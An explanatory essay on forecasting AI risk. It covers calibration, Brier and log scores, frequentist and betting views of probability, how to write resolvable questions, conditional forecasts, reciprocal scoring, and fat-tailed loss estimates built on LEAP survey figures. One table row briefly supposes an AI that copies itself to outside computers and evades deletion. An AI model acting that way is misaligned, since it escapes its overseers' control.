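# Which AI risk questions can be given calibrated probabilities

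## What a calibrated probability is and when it tells you something

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 100 per cent. People now make such forecasts about many risks from artificial intelligence, from a model reaching a certain benchmark score next year to human extinction. Some forecasters have a long record of predictions that others have checked against what happened, while some have no record on similar questions. A reader who sees only "10 per cent" cannot tell whether the forecaster has such a record.

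On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the posts and called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". By September 9, Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger had also described the risk from existing models as low, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how extinction would happen.

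The critics objected more to the figure than to the worry behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepted that AI poses serious risks, but argued that stating a probability makes lay readers assume expertise and evidence that nobody has. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign", but also changed Hubinger's deadline from a decade to 2030, which makes it a different forecast. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, pointed out that nobody has a formula for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. Wright added that Hubinger had earlier put existential risk from AI at around 80 per cent. Hubinger's two figures are compatible, since "more than 10 per cent" sets only a minimum and existential risk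 with no deadline covers more than extinction within ten years. But the forecast is loose, because "more than 10 per cent" could mean 11 per cent or 80.

The economist Tim Harford made the objection more precise. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalled how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague forecasters: tie the forecast to something measurable, then "set a deadline and wait". Harford wrote that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who gives a probability of 10 to 20 per cent, said that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", in an interview quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The dispute continued in late November, when Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, challenged the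 blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the probability of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

### Calibration and informativeness

Forecasters are calibrated when events they give an x per cent probability happen about x per cent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Here is an invented record of 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Probability given | Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened |
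|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Real records are never this neat, and luck affects small ones a lot. A forecaster whose "70 per cent" events have only a 60 per cent chance of happening would still see 14 or more out of 20 happen about one time in four.

Such a table can't show whether a single forecast is calibrated. If a person says 10 per cent only once, the share of those forecasts that came true can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Calibration is therefore a property of a forecaster's general practice, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues. A good forecaster's "17 per cent" for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17 per cent about many other things, and roughly 17 per cent of them happened. Assessing Hubinger's figure requires knowing which set of forecasts it belongs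 to and how well that set has matched outcomes.

Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. In the table, 30 of the 100 events happened. Someone who knew only this base rate (how often the event happens among comparable cases) could answer "30 per cent" to every question and be perfectly calibrated too, but those answers wouldn't help anyone tell the events that will happen from those that won't. Forecasts are informative when they separate the two better than a simple baseline like this one.

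A badly calibrated forecaster can even be far more useful than a well-calibrated one. If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 90 per cent to each event that happens and 10 per cent to each that does not. The second is miscalibrated, because the "90 per cent" events happen every time, but is closer to the truth on every event. The philosopher James Joyce raised this difficulty in 1998, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite it as a reason why some authors think calibration is a poor measure when used alone.

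Scoring rules deal with this by grading each probability once the outcome is known, so the average score reflects both calibration and informativeness. Two are in common use. In both, p is the probability given to the event.

- The Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.
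- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever in fact happened. Closer to zero is better. The same forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not.

The forecaster in the table has an average Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.21 for the person who always says 30 per cent. Their average logarithmic scores are −0.46 and −0.61. The forecaster does better under both rules, a difference that calibration alone did not show.

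Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters can also expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the true chance is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, but a forecaster who gives a 0 per cent chance to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

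Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the proof of the honesty result assumes the forecaster has one definite probability in mind. A person whose honest answer is "anywhere from nearly nothing to 20 per cent" does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider plausible, which the high end can pull well above the median.

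### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability has two main senses, which got mixed up in the September quarrel. In one, a probability is a frequency. For example, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could redo the calculation. On the strict version of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls finite frequentism, a probability is simply the proportion of such outcomes within a chosen group of actual cases. This view has a problem with events that happen only once. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Human extinction can also happen only once, so a strict frequentist has no number to give for it.

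In the other sense, a probability is a degree of belief, and the difficulty is measuring it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed using betting prices. On his definition, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

Prices like these have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone values a £1 bet on candidate A winning an election at 10p, a £1 bet on candidate B at 20p, and a £1 bet on "A or B" at 25p. An opponent can sell this person the first two bets for 30p and buy the third from them for 25p. If A or B wins, the person collects £1 and pays out £1; if neither wins, no bet pays out. Either way, the person loses 5p. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is open to a Dutch book exactly when their betting prices break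 the rules of probability.

Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, did not need literal bets, because in a sense every decision is one. Suppose a person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if some event X happens and C if it doesn't. If u stands for how much the person values each result, then

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If C is worth 0 to this person, B is worth 100 and A is worth 30, the choice implies a probability of 0.3 for X. In 1954 Leonard Savage built a fuller theory on the same idea. He showed that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if guided by a single set of probabilities. This is the best argument against refusing to give any numbers. A government that spends nothing to guard against a disaster is acting as if the disaster were unlikely or would do little harm, even if no minister has written down a figure.

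The argument shows only that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another. One consistent person can have a p(doom) of 0.1 per cent and another a p(doom) of 95 per cent. Bets are also a poor way to measure how likely someone thinks the end of the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds if it did. It is hard to see what the price of that bet measured. Ramsey himself wanted more than consistency. He wrote that when a person sees a yellow toadstool and thinks it unwholesome, the best degree of belief to have is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This standard is a form of calibration, so applying it requires many similar cases.

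### Knight, Keynes and unmeasurable uncertainty

Two economists argued that some uncertainties have no usable probability. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or the obsolescence of a new invention.

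Neither Knight nor Keynes thought that this excuses anyone from acting. Knight observed that a person facing an isolated case turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and treats it as any other probability. Keynes thought the need to decide forces people to behave as if they had done the calculation. Both are therefore close to Ramsey on how people act, but they differ from him on whether the resulting number measures anything beyond the opinion of the person who produced it.

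Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a modern case for giving numerical probabilities even to one-off events. "Unlikely" could mean 5 per cent or 25 per cent, and people would act differently on the two. Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. A fair coin gets 50 per cent, and so does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction; anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a number can ask. That seems right, but Alexander thereby concedes the critics' main concern, that two identical percentages can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with probabilities for one-off events. For AI extinction, however, they find no comparable past cases and no tested theory to calculate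 from, which leaves only judgement, and no way of checking whose judgement is good. They do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark scores.

### Three tests for a stated probability

If that is where the disagreement lies, arguing about what probability really is will not sort good AI numbers from bad ones. Three practical tests get further:

1. An outcome could settle the question.
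2. Forecasts of that kind have been informative.
3. The number is precise enough to change a decision.

Outcomes can only partly test Hubinger's forecast. If people are still alive in September 2036, they will know that extinction did not happen within the decade, but if it did happen, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Survival would also be little evidence against most forecasts, since someone who says 11 per cent and someone who says 0.1 per cent both expect it.

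Whether forecasts have been informative depends on who made them and what they were about, and most of the evidence comes from a few groups. Superforecasters, a term from Tetlock's research, are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range world events. Many are trained to combine different sorts of information and resist common biases. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts on them.

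The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a standing group of experts a series of questions about AI's progress and effects. Surveying the same people over time lets the institute see how their views change and, as deadlines pass, how accurate they were. Metaculus is a website where members of the public post probabilities on many kinds of questions, including ones about AI. It combines the answers into a single forecast and scores forecasters once the outcome is known.

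A forecaster's good record on elections or ceasefires does not automatically carry over to other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who claims, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take the election record as a reason to believe the claim. It is harder to say how far a record of forecasting next year's AI benchmarks carries over to AI disasters, because those subjects partly overlap.

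Some decisions need more precise probabilities than others. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of £100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 per cent, the break-even probability at which buying and not buying have the same expected value. An honest range of 2 to 20 per cent is then precise enough, but a range of 0.01 to 12 per cent doesn't settle the decision because it includes values on both sides of 1 per cent. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why a colleague founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety: if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1 per cent is a supposition. If the reduction were a thousand times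 smaller, which no evidence rules out, the expected number would be about eight thousand. That might still justify a small institute, though perhaps not ahead of other ways to spend the money.

A precise and accurate forecast can also be irrelevant to the decision. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, and the forecast may well have been right. But they had not asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles.

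## Writing a question that an outcome can settle

Two people who disagree about whether AI will "get out of control" could watch the same events for ten years and both claim to have been right. A question resolves when an agreed source settles it at an agreed date, as true or false or as a number. To get there, its author has to choose an event, a threshold, a date, a judge and any conditions. One possible rewrite is:

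> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will an AI system do something its operator did not authorise that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to a national government's investigation published by the end of 2032?

Each choice makes the question easier to settle and drops something that people may have meant by "out of control".

| Choice | In the new question | What it leaves out |
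|---|---|---|
| Event | An action the operator did not authorise | Harm from an AI that does exactly what a criminal tells it to do |
| Threshold | 50 deaths or $100 billion | An AI that copies itself to outside computers and evades deletion for months, but hurts nobody |
| Date | End of 2030 | Anything later, including a slow loss of human influence |
| Judge | A published government investigation | A disaster that governments hide, or that leaves no government |
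| Conditions | None | The difference a law or a safety measure would make |

The threshold comes from a LEAP survey of May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event of that size before the end of 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The question covered any such event, and forecasters most often had cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure in mind. The 62 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI gets out of control.

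### Clear questions about less relevant things

A question on Metaculus shows how much clarity and relevance can differ. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) sounds as if it asks about a machine that can do whatever a person can. The combined forecast of about 2,800 people has stood at 96 per cent.

The criteria, which Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* quotes for a prediction market on the same test with an earlier deadline, describe an exam. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, the same questions. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students, everyone may use the internet, and a third party marks the answers blind. A machine could pass this exam without being able to hold down a job, run a laboratory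 or pursue a goal for a month. The 96 per cent is therefore a reasonable answer to a narrow question, and we can infer little from it about whether the machine would be dangerous.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think this is a general problem. Forecasting platforms need concrete criteria, which usually describe something easier than the broad idea, so platform forecasts probably give earlier dates than surveys do. Wording also affects survey results. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Part of that gap is reasonable, since companies may be slow to use machines that already exist, but 69 years is a large difference between two phrases that many readers would treat as the same.

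An exam can settle a question only if somebody holds it. If nobody does, the Manifold market resolves according to its creator's estimate of whether an existing AI could pass, so its 74 per cent probability is partly a forecast of one person's opinion. Metaculus annulled a question on when an AI program would become better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, which left its forecasters without a result.

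A panel of experts can also judge the outcome, but then a forecaster's answer may not be a probability. One LEAP question had respondents estimate what share of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each of several scenarios as the closest to what had happened. Someone who was almost certain that 30 per cent of the panel would pick the slow scenario should answer "30 per cent", even though that is not their probability of slow progress. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

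### How wording decides a near miss

LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count, because the models had already been released and the question was about initial release.

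That follows the wording, although many people who saw the headline "50 per cent" would have thought the event had just happened. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* describes Fable as released to the public and Mythos 5 as not, so someone could also argue that the order did hold back the first public release of Mythos 5. "On safety grounds" is even harder to settle, because it depends on a government's motives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited national security, while Gizmodo suspected that the order had more to do with the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. Separate questions about orders before and after release would have avoided the confusion over timing, and naming the legal powers that count would have removed the need to judge motives.

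### Conditional and causal forecasts

People who have to make a decision usually want to know what it would change. Comparing two forecasts, one if they act and one if they don't, may not tell them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027. In that case, the answer doesn't tell a voter whether a Democratic win would harm the economy.

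The same thing happens with AI policy. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The answer was 62 per cent if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and 8 per cent if it did not. The model's explanation put the chance of a pause at 1.5 per cent and treated a pause as a sign that some shock had forced Congress to act. That shock would account for both the law and the damage, so the gap between the two probabilities is not strong evidence against a pause.

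Here is an invented set of 1,000 possible futures in which a pause helps and the conditional forecasts still make it look terrible.

| Type of future | Number | Number with a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, then a pause | 10 | 6 |
| Shock, no pause | 10 | 8 |
| No shock, no pause | 980 | 49 |

If the two groups of shocks are otherwise alike, a pause cuts the chance of a disaster after a shock from 80 to 60 per cent. Yet the overall probability of a disaster is 60 per cent with a pause (6 in 10) and about 6 per cent without one (57 in 990). Both conditional forecasts are accurate. LEAP found that experts think an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 10 per cent of the people alive, is about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. That comparison calls for similar caution, because worlds with rapid progress may differ in other ways too.

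FutureSearch thinks forecasts can be read as estimates of a decision's effects when one identifiable person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. A grant to a charity can meet all four conditions. A law that needs Congress and the president fails the first, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed its own example. Alexander mentions another approach, in which an AI forecasts many combinations of circumstances and compares cases that differ only in the decision. This works if the forecaster has thought of every important factor that affects both the decision and the outcome, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

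Such a study is difficult because history happens only once, but a simulation can be run again. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and played on from there. This separates P(Y | X), the chance of Y in games where X happens by itself, from P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y when somebody makes X happen. A civilisation that has become rich by itself is probably well run, so its later success overstates the effect of a gift of gold.

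In a larger follow-up, a second paper titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of forecast in different simulators. They paused eight Freeciv games and replayed each 1,000 times. They told 24 AI models one true fact about what happened after the pause and asked for new forecasts. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they got the size of the change wrong, and none forecast better than the base rate from other games, which did not take the fact into account.

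To test forecasts about interventions, the researchers asked models how many people would catch a disease in a simulated epidemic after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. That is encouraging, but epidemics follow well-known equations, and nobody has anything comparable for a pause in AI training. According to the June paper, skill at Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

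### Baselines and forecasts that change the outcome

A conditional question also needs a clear baseline. "How likely is an AI catastrophe if nobody does any safety work?" lacks one, because AI companies already do some safety work, and much of what makes a model safe also makes it usable. A forecaster can't tell whether to imagine a world without alignment research, without testing before release, or without customers who complain when a product misbehaves.

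The ordinary forecast can't serve as this baseline because it already includes some chance that people will take the measure. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking for three probabilities: one with no condition, one that assumes the policy starts immediately, and one that assumes it does not. Its study of Covid policies shows why the starting point matters. A national ban on large gatherings may seem to save few lives if local bans have already made such gatherings rare. A new AI safety rule could likewise seem to have little effect if companies already do most of what it requires.

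Publishing a forecast may also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Their example is Moore's Law, a prediction about progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as a target. Forecasts of danger can make the danger less likely. If a forecast of 30 per cent alarms a government into measures that cut the risk to 5 per cent, the disaster will probably not happen and the forecaster will look alarmist, even if 30 per cent was right for a world without those measures. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to have a similar effect, by prompting protective rules before any AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

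### Markets and bets on extinction

Prediction markets can pay out only on events that people observe. A share that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, who either gets nothing because humanity survives or is not alive to collect. Its price should therefore be close to zero, however likely traders think extinction is.

A loan avoids part of this problem. A sceptic gives a worried person £100 now, and the worried person pays back a larger sum in ten years if people still exist. Suppose the interest rate on ordinary loans is 5 per cent a year. Someone who sees no chance of extinction would consider £163 a fair repayment. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance would be willing to repay up to £163 / 0.9, or about £181, which is equivalent to 6.1 per cent interest a year. The disagreement about extinction therefore changes the annual interest rate by roughly one percentage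 point, and doubts about whether the borrower will repay could easily change it by more.

Long-dated markets on events that people would survive have problems too. Sarma and colleagues note that traders' money stays locked up for years, and that a rich trader with a stake in AI companies can move the price when few others are trading. Conditional markets refund everyone if the condition isn't met. If the condition were a pause with a 1.5 per cent chance of happening, traders would nearly always get their money back, so they would have little reason to do research.

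Markets are more useful for precise questions that resolve soon, so one option is to find near-term questions that bear on a distant one. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find events that would be informative about extinction from AI by 2100. It reported initial evidence that the interviews produced more valuable questions than the usual methods. The near-term questions can resolve, but deriving a probability of extinction from their answers still requires judgement.

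### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring, the method used in the XPT, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each forecaster studies the question and submits a forecast.
3. The organiser finds each team's median.
4. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to the other team's median.

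They illustrate the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three agree. A lazy answer is 0, a quick search gives 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreeing on any of these wins the prize, so the forecasters have no incentive to choose the careful answer. But if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that somebody will, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone believes that careful forecasters reach the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy here as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking to each other.

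The objection is that this rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is true. *Reciprocal Scoring* includes a model that makes the worry precise. Let α be how much a forecaster cares about the truth and π how much they care about the prize. Their best report is

f = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

If forecasters expect everyone else's evidence to centre on the truth, the two estimates are equal and forecasters do best by reporting honestly. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 1 per cent and expects the others to average 3 per cent should report 2.6 per cent if they care four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect bias from people with strong records. That is persuasive for elections, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT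 also still disagreed after months of discussion, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that careful forecasters converge.

The evidence for the method comes from easier questions. In one experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. Those rewarded for matching superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for matching the outcome, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the first group did slightly worse than the second. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel, not one another's. That panel was itself competing to match the real outcomes, and a tournament on extinction would lack that link to real outcomes.

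In August 2020, two teams in a second study forecast US Covid deaths under various policies. They ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both teams' forecasts of deaths were too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was about 15 per cent.

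In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for existential risks, arguing that even modest gains in knowledge over the next one to five years could save many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the Covid results but doubt that they apply to AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that so little evidence bears on AI extinction that more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They also note that the XPT has published its medians, so later forecasters can easily copy them. If a new tournament produced the same median, its forecasters might have reached that view independently, or they might only have read the first report.

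## Yes-or-no questions, how-much questions and fat tails

A good answer to a yes-or-no question can be nearly useless for a how-much question, and vice versa. A yes-or-no question is about whether an event happens, so one with a threshold of 50 deaths resolves the same way whether AI kills 50 people or 50 million. The answer to a how-much question, such as "How many people will AI kill by 2050?", is a quantity.

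Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme risks, has pressed this point for two decades. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expected the market to rise but had bet on a fall. The two positions were consistent because a rise was more likely, but a fall would probably be much larger. Taleb also describes how the bank Morgan Stanley predicted the American housing crisis and still lost $10 billion on it, because its trades were set up to profit from a mild decline and lost money in a severe one.

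### The four quadrants

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) sorts decisions by whether their payoffs are simple or complex and whether the tails are thin or fat. A decision has a simple payoff if all that matters is whether something happens, and a complex payoff if the size of the result also matters. Weight has a thin tail, so adding the heaviest person on the planet to a group of 1,000 people barely changes their total weight. Wealth has a fat tail, which means that a few extreme cases can make up much of the total, and adding Bill Gates to the same group raises its total wealth more than 100,000-fold.

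Here is the map with an AI question in each cell.

| | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple payoff | First quadrant: Will any AI model score above 90 per cent on a given exam by the end of 2027? | Second quadrant: Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people by 2050? |
| Complex payoff | Third quadrant: How many hours a week will AI save the average office worker in 2028? | Fourth quadrant: How many people will AI-driven events kill by 2050? |

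Taleb thinks statistics works very well in the first quadrant and surprisingly well in the third, where no single worker can save more than 168 hours a week. In the second quadrant, an event may be enormous, but the forecaster needs only its probability. In the fourth, he advises against basing any decision on statistical claims, for three reasons.

People observe events but never the distribution that produced them. Many distributions can fit the same past events and still give different probabilities for disasters larger than any on record, so the rarer the event, the more its estimated probability depends on theory.

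Estimating how often rare events happen also requires long records. By Taleb's rough rule, an event that happens every 1,000 days requires about 3,000 days of data, and one that happens every 5,000 days requires 15,000 or more. In the fourth quadrant, the events with the least data also do the most damage. The worst may be missing from the records altogether, since people and firms that a disaster wiped out do not contribute data.

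The third reason is that averages settle very slowly when tails are fat. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) examined daily prices for 43 financial variables using kurtosis, a standard measure of how extreme the movements are. A single day accounted for 94 per cent of the kurtosis in 46 years of silver prices. If the movements had followed a bell curve, the largest of 10,000 daily movements would have accounted for about 0.6 per cent. An analyst whose data stopped the day before would have had a very different estimate of how extreme silver's price movements are.

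The AI question in the fourth quadrant is there partly as a precaution. Taleb treats unknown distributions as fat-tailed, and nobody has a long record of deaths from AI from which to measure the tail.

Extinction belongs in the second quadrant because it either happens or does not. If it happens, everyone dies, so there is no uncertain size to estimate. Taleb's table of decisions lists "life/death" as true-or-false and puts epidemics with the decisions that depend on size. The argument about complex payoffs therefore does not rule out a probability of extinction. The separate objection about missing data still applies, and is a good reason to doubt any particular figure.

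### What the tail exponent does to the average

The usual model of a fat tail is a power law. Beyond some threshold K, the chance that a loss exceeds x, given that it has passed K, is

P(X > x | X > K) = (K / x)^a.

The number a is the tail exponent. The lower it is, the more slowly the chance of a loss falls as its size grows, and the fatter the tail. To find the average loss beyond K, start with K itself, since every such loss is at least that large, and add the area under the curve above K. If a is above 1, that area is K / (a − 1), so

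average loss beyond K = K + K / (a − 1) = aK / (a − 1).

The average size of an event beyond the threshold K is 3K when a = 1.5 and 11K when a = 1.1. If K is 50 deaths, those averages are 150 and 550 deaths, even if forecasters know the chance of passing 50 equally well in both cases.

Telling an exponent of 1.5 from one of 1.1 takes a lot of data. Out of 20 events past K, on average about 0.6 should exceed 10K if the exponent is 1.5 and about 1.6 if it is 1.1, so a record with one such event fits either. If the exponent is 1 or less, the area above K is infinite, and so is the average.

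The probability of a failure and the expected loss can move in opposite directions, so a forecaster who tracks only the yes-or-no question may report that things have become safer when expected deaths have risen. Suppose hospitals replace many separate AI systems with one shared system, and the chance of a fatal failure in a given year falls from 20 to 5 per cent. If a failure used to kill 100 people and would now kill 10,000, expected deaths rise from 20 to 500 a year.

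### The exponent implied by LEAP's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey can be used to try this on AI. Its median forecasts were 62 per cent for at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and 2 per cent for an AI catastrophe by then. If both outcomes are treated as thresholds for deaths, the forecasts give two points on a curve, which is enough to calculate an exponent.

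1. Turn each probability p into an expected number of events, −ln(1 − p). This gives 0.968 for the smaller threshold and 0.0202 for the larger. Over the 24.5 years from the survey to the end of 2050, that is one event about every 25 years and one about every 1,200 years.
2. Divide one by the other. Events past the smaller threshold are about 48 times as frequent.
3. Compare the thresholds. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, or 16.6 million times 50.
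4. The exponent is ln 48 / ln 16,600,000, which is about 0.23.

The first step assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate, which fits the experts' views on timing fairly well. They put even odds on such an event happening by 2035 if it happens at all, and a constant rate gives almost exactly the same odds.

An exponent of 0.23 is extremely low. Each time the death toll grows tenfold, the rate of events falls by only about 40 per cent. If the toll had no upper limit, its average would be infinite.

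There is a limit, of course, because AI cannot kill more people than exist. If H is the ceiling and every event that would pass it counts as H, the average loss beyond K becomes

K × [(H / K)^(1 − a) − a] / (1 − a).

With K at 50 and H at 8.3 billion, the average event past the threshold kills roughly 130 million people. About nine in ten of these events kill fewer than a million people, and together they account for only about 0.02 per cent of expected deaths. One in 48 kills at least 830 million people, and these events account for about 96 per cent of expected deaths. Multiplying the 62 per cent by the threshold would give 31 expected deaths, which is too low by a factor of about four million.

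A ceiling makes the average finite, but the average then depends mostly on where the ceiling is. If something guaranteed that no AI event could kill more than a million people, the same curve would give an average of about 130,000, a thousand times lower. Taleb's claim that analysts can ignore a distant ceiling, such as the number of people a catastrophe could kill, therefore seems wrong for AI with an exponent this low. The ceiling matters much less at higher exponents. A ceiling at 1,000 times the threshold cuts the average from 11K to about 6K when a is 1.1, and barely changes it when a is 1.5.

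The exponent is rough, and it describes the experts' opinions rather than any measured losses. Several things could change it:

- An event can count towards the 62 per cent through its cost alone. If only half of that probability came from events with at least 50 deaths, the exponent would be about 0.18.
- LEAP treats $100 billion as comparable to 50 deaths, but the severity scale that MIT FutureTech used in a survey of AI experts puts losses of $100 billion and more in the same band as over a million deaths. Reading LEAP's smaller threshold as a million deaths raises the exponent to about 0.58.
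- The smaller threshold is about one event, while the catastrophe question counts deaths over five years, so many separate events could add up to a catastrophe.
- The medians come from two questions, so the pair may not match any single expert's view.
- The median catastrophe forecast is 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid, which would make the exponent about 0.27 or 0.18.

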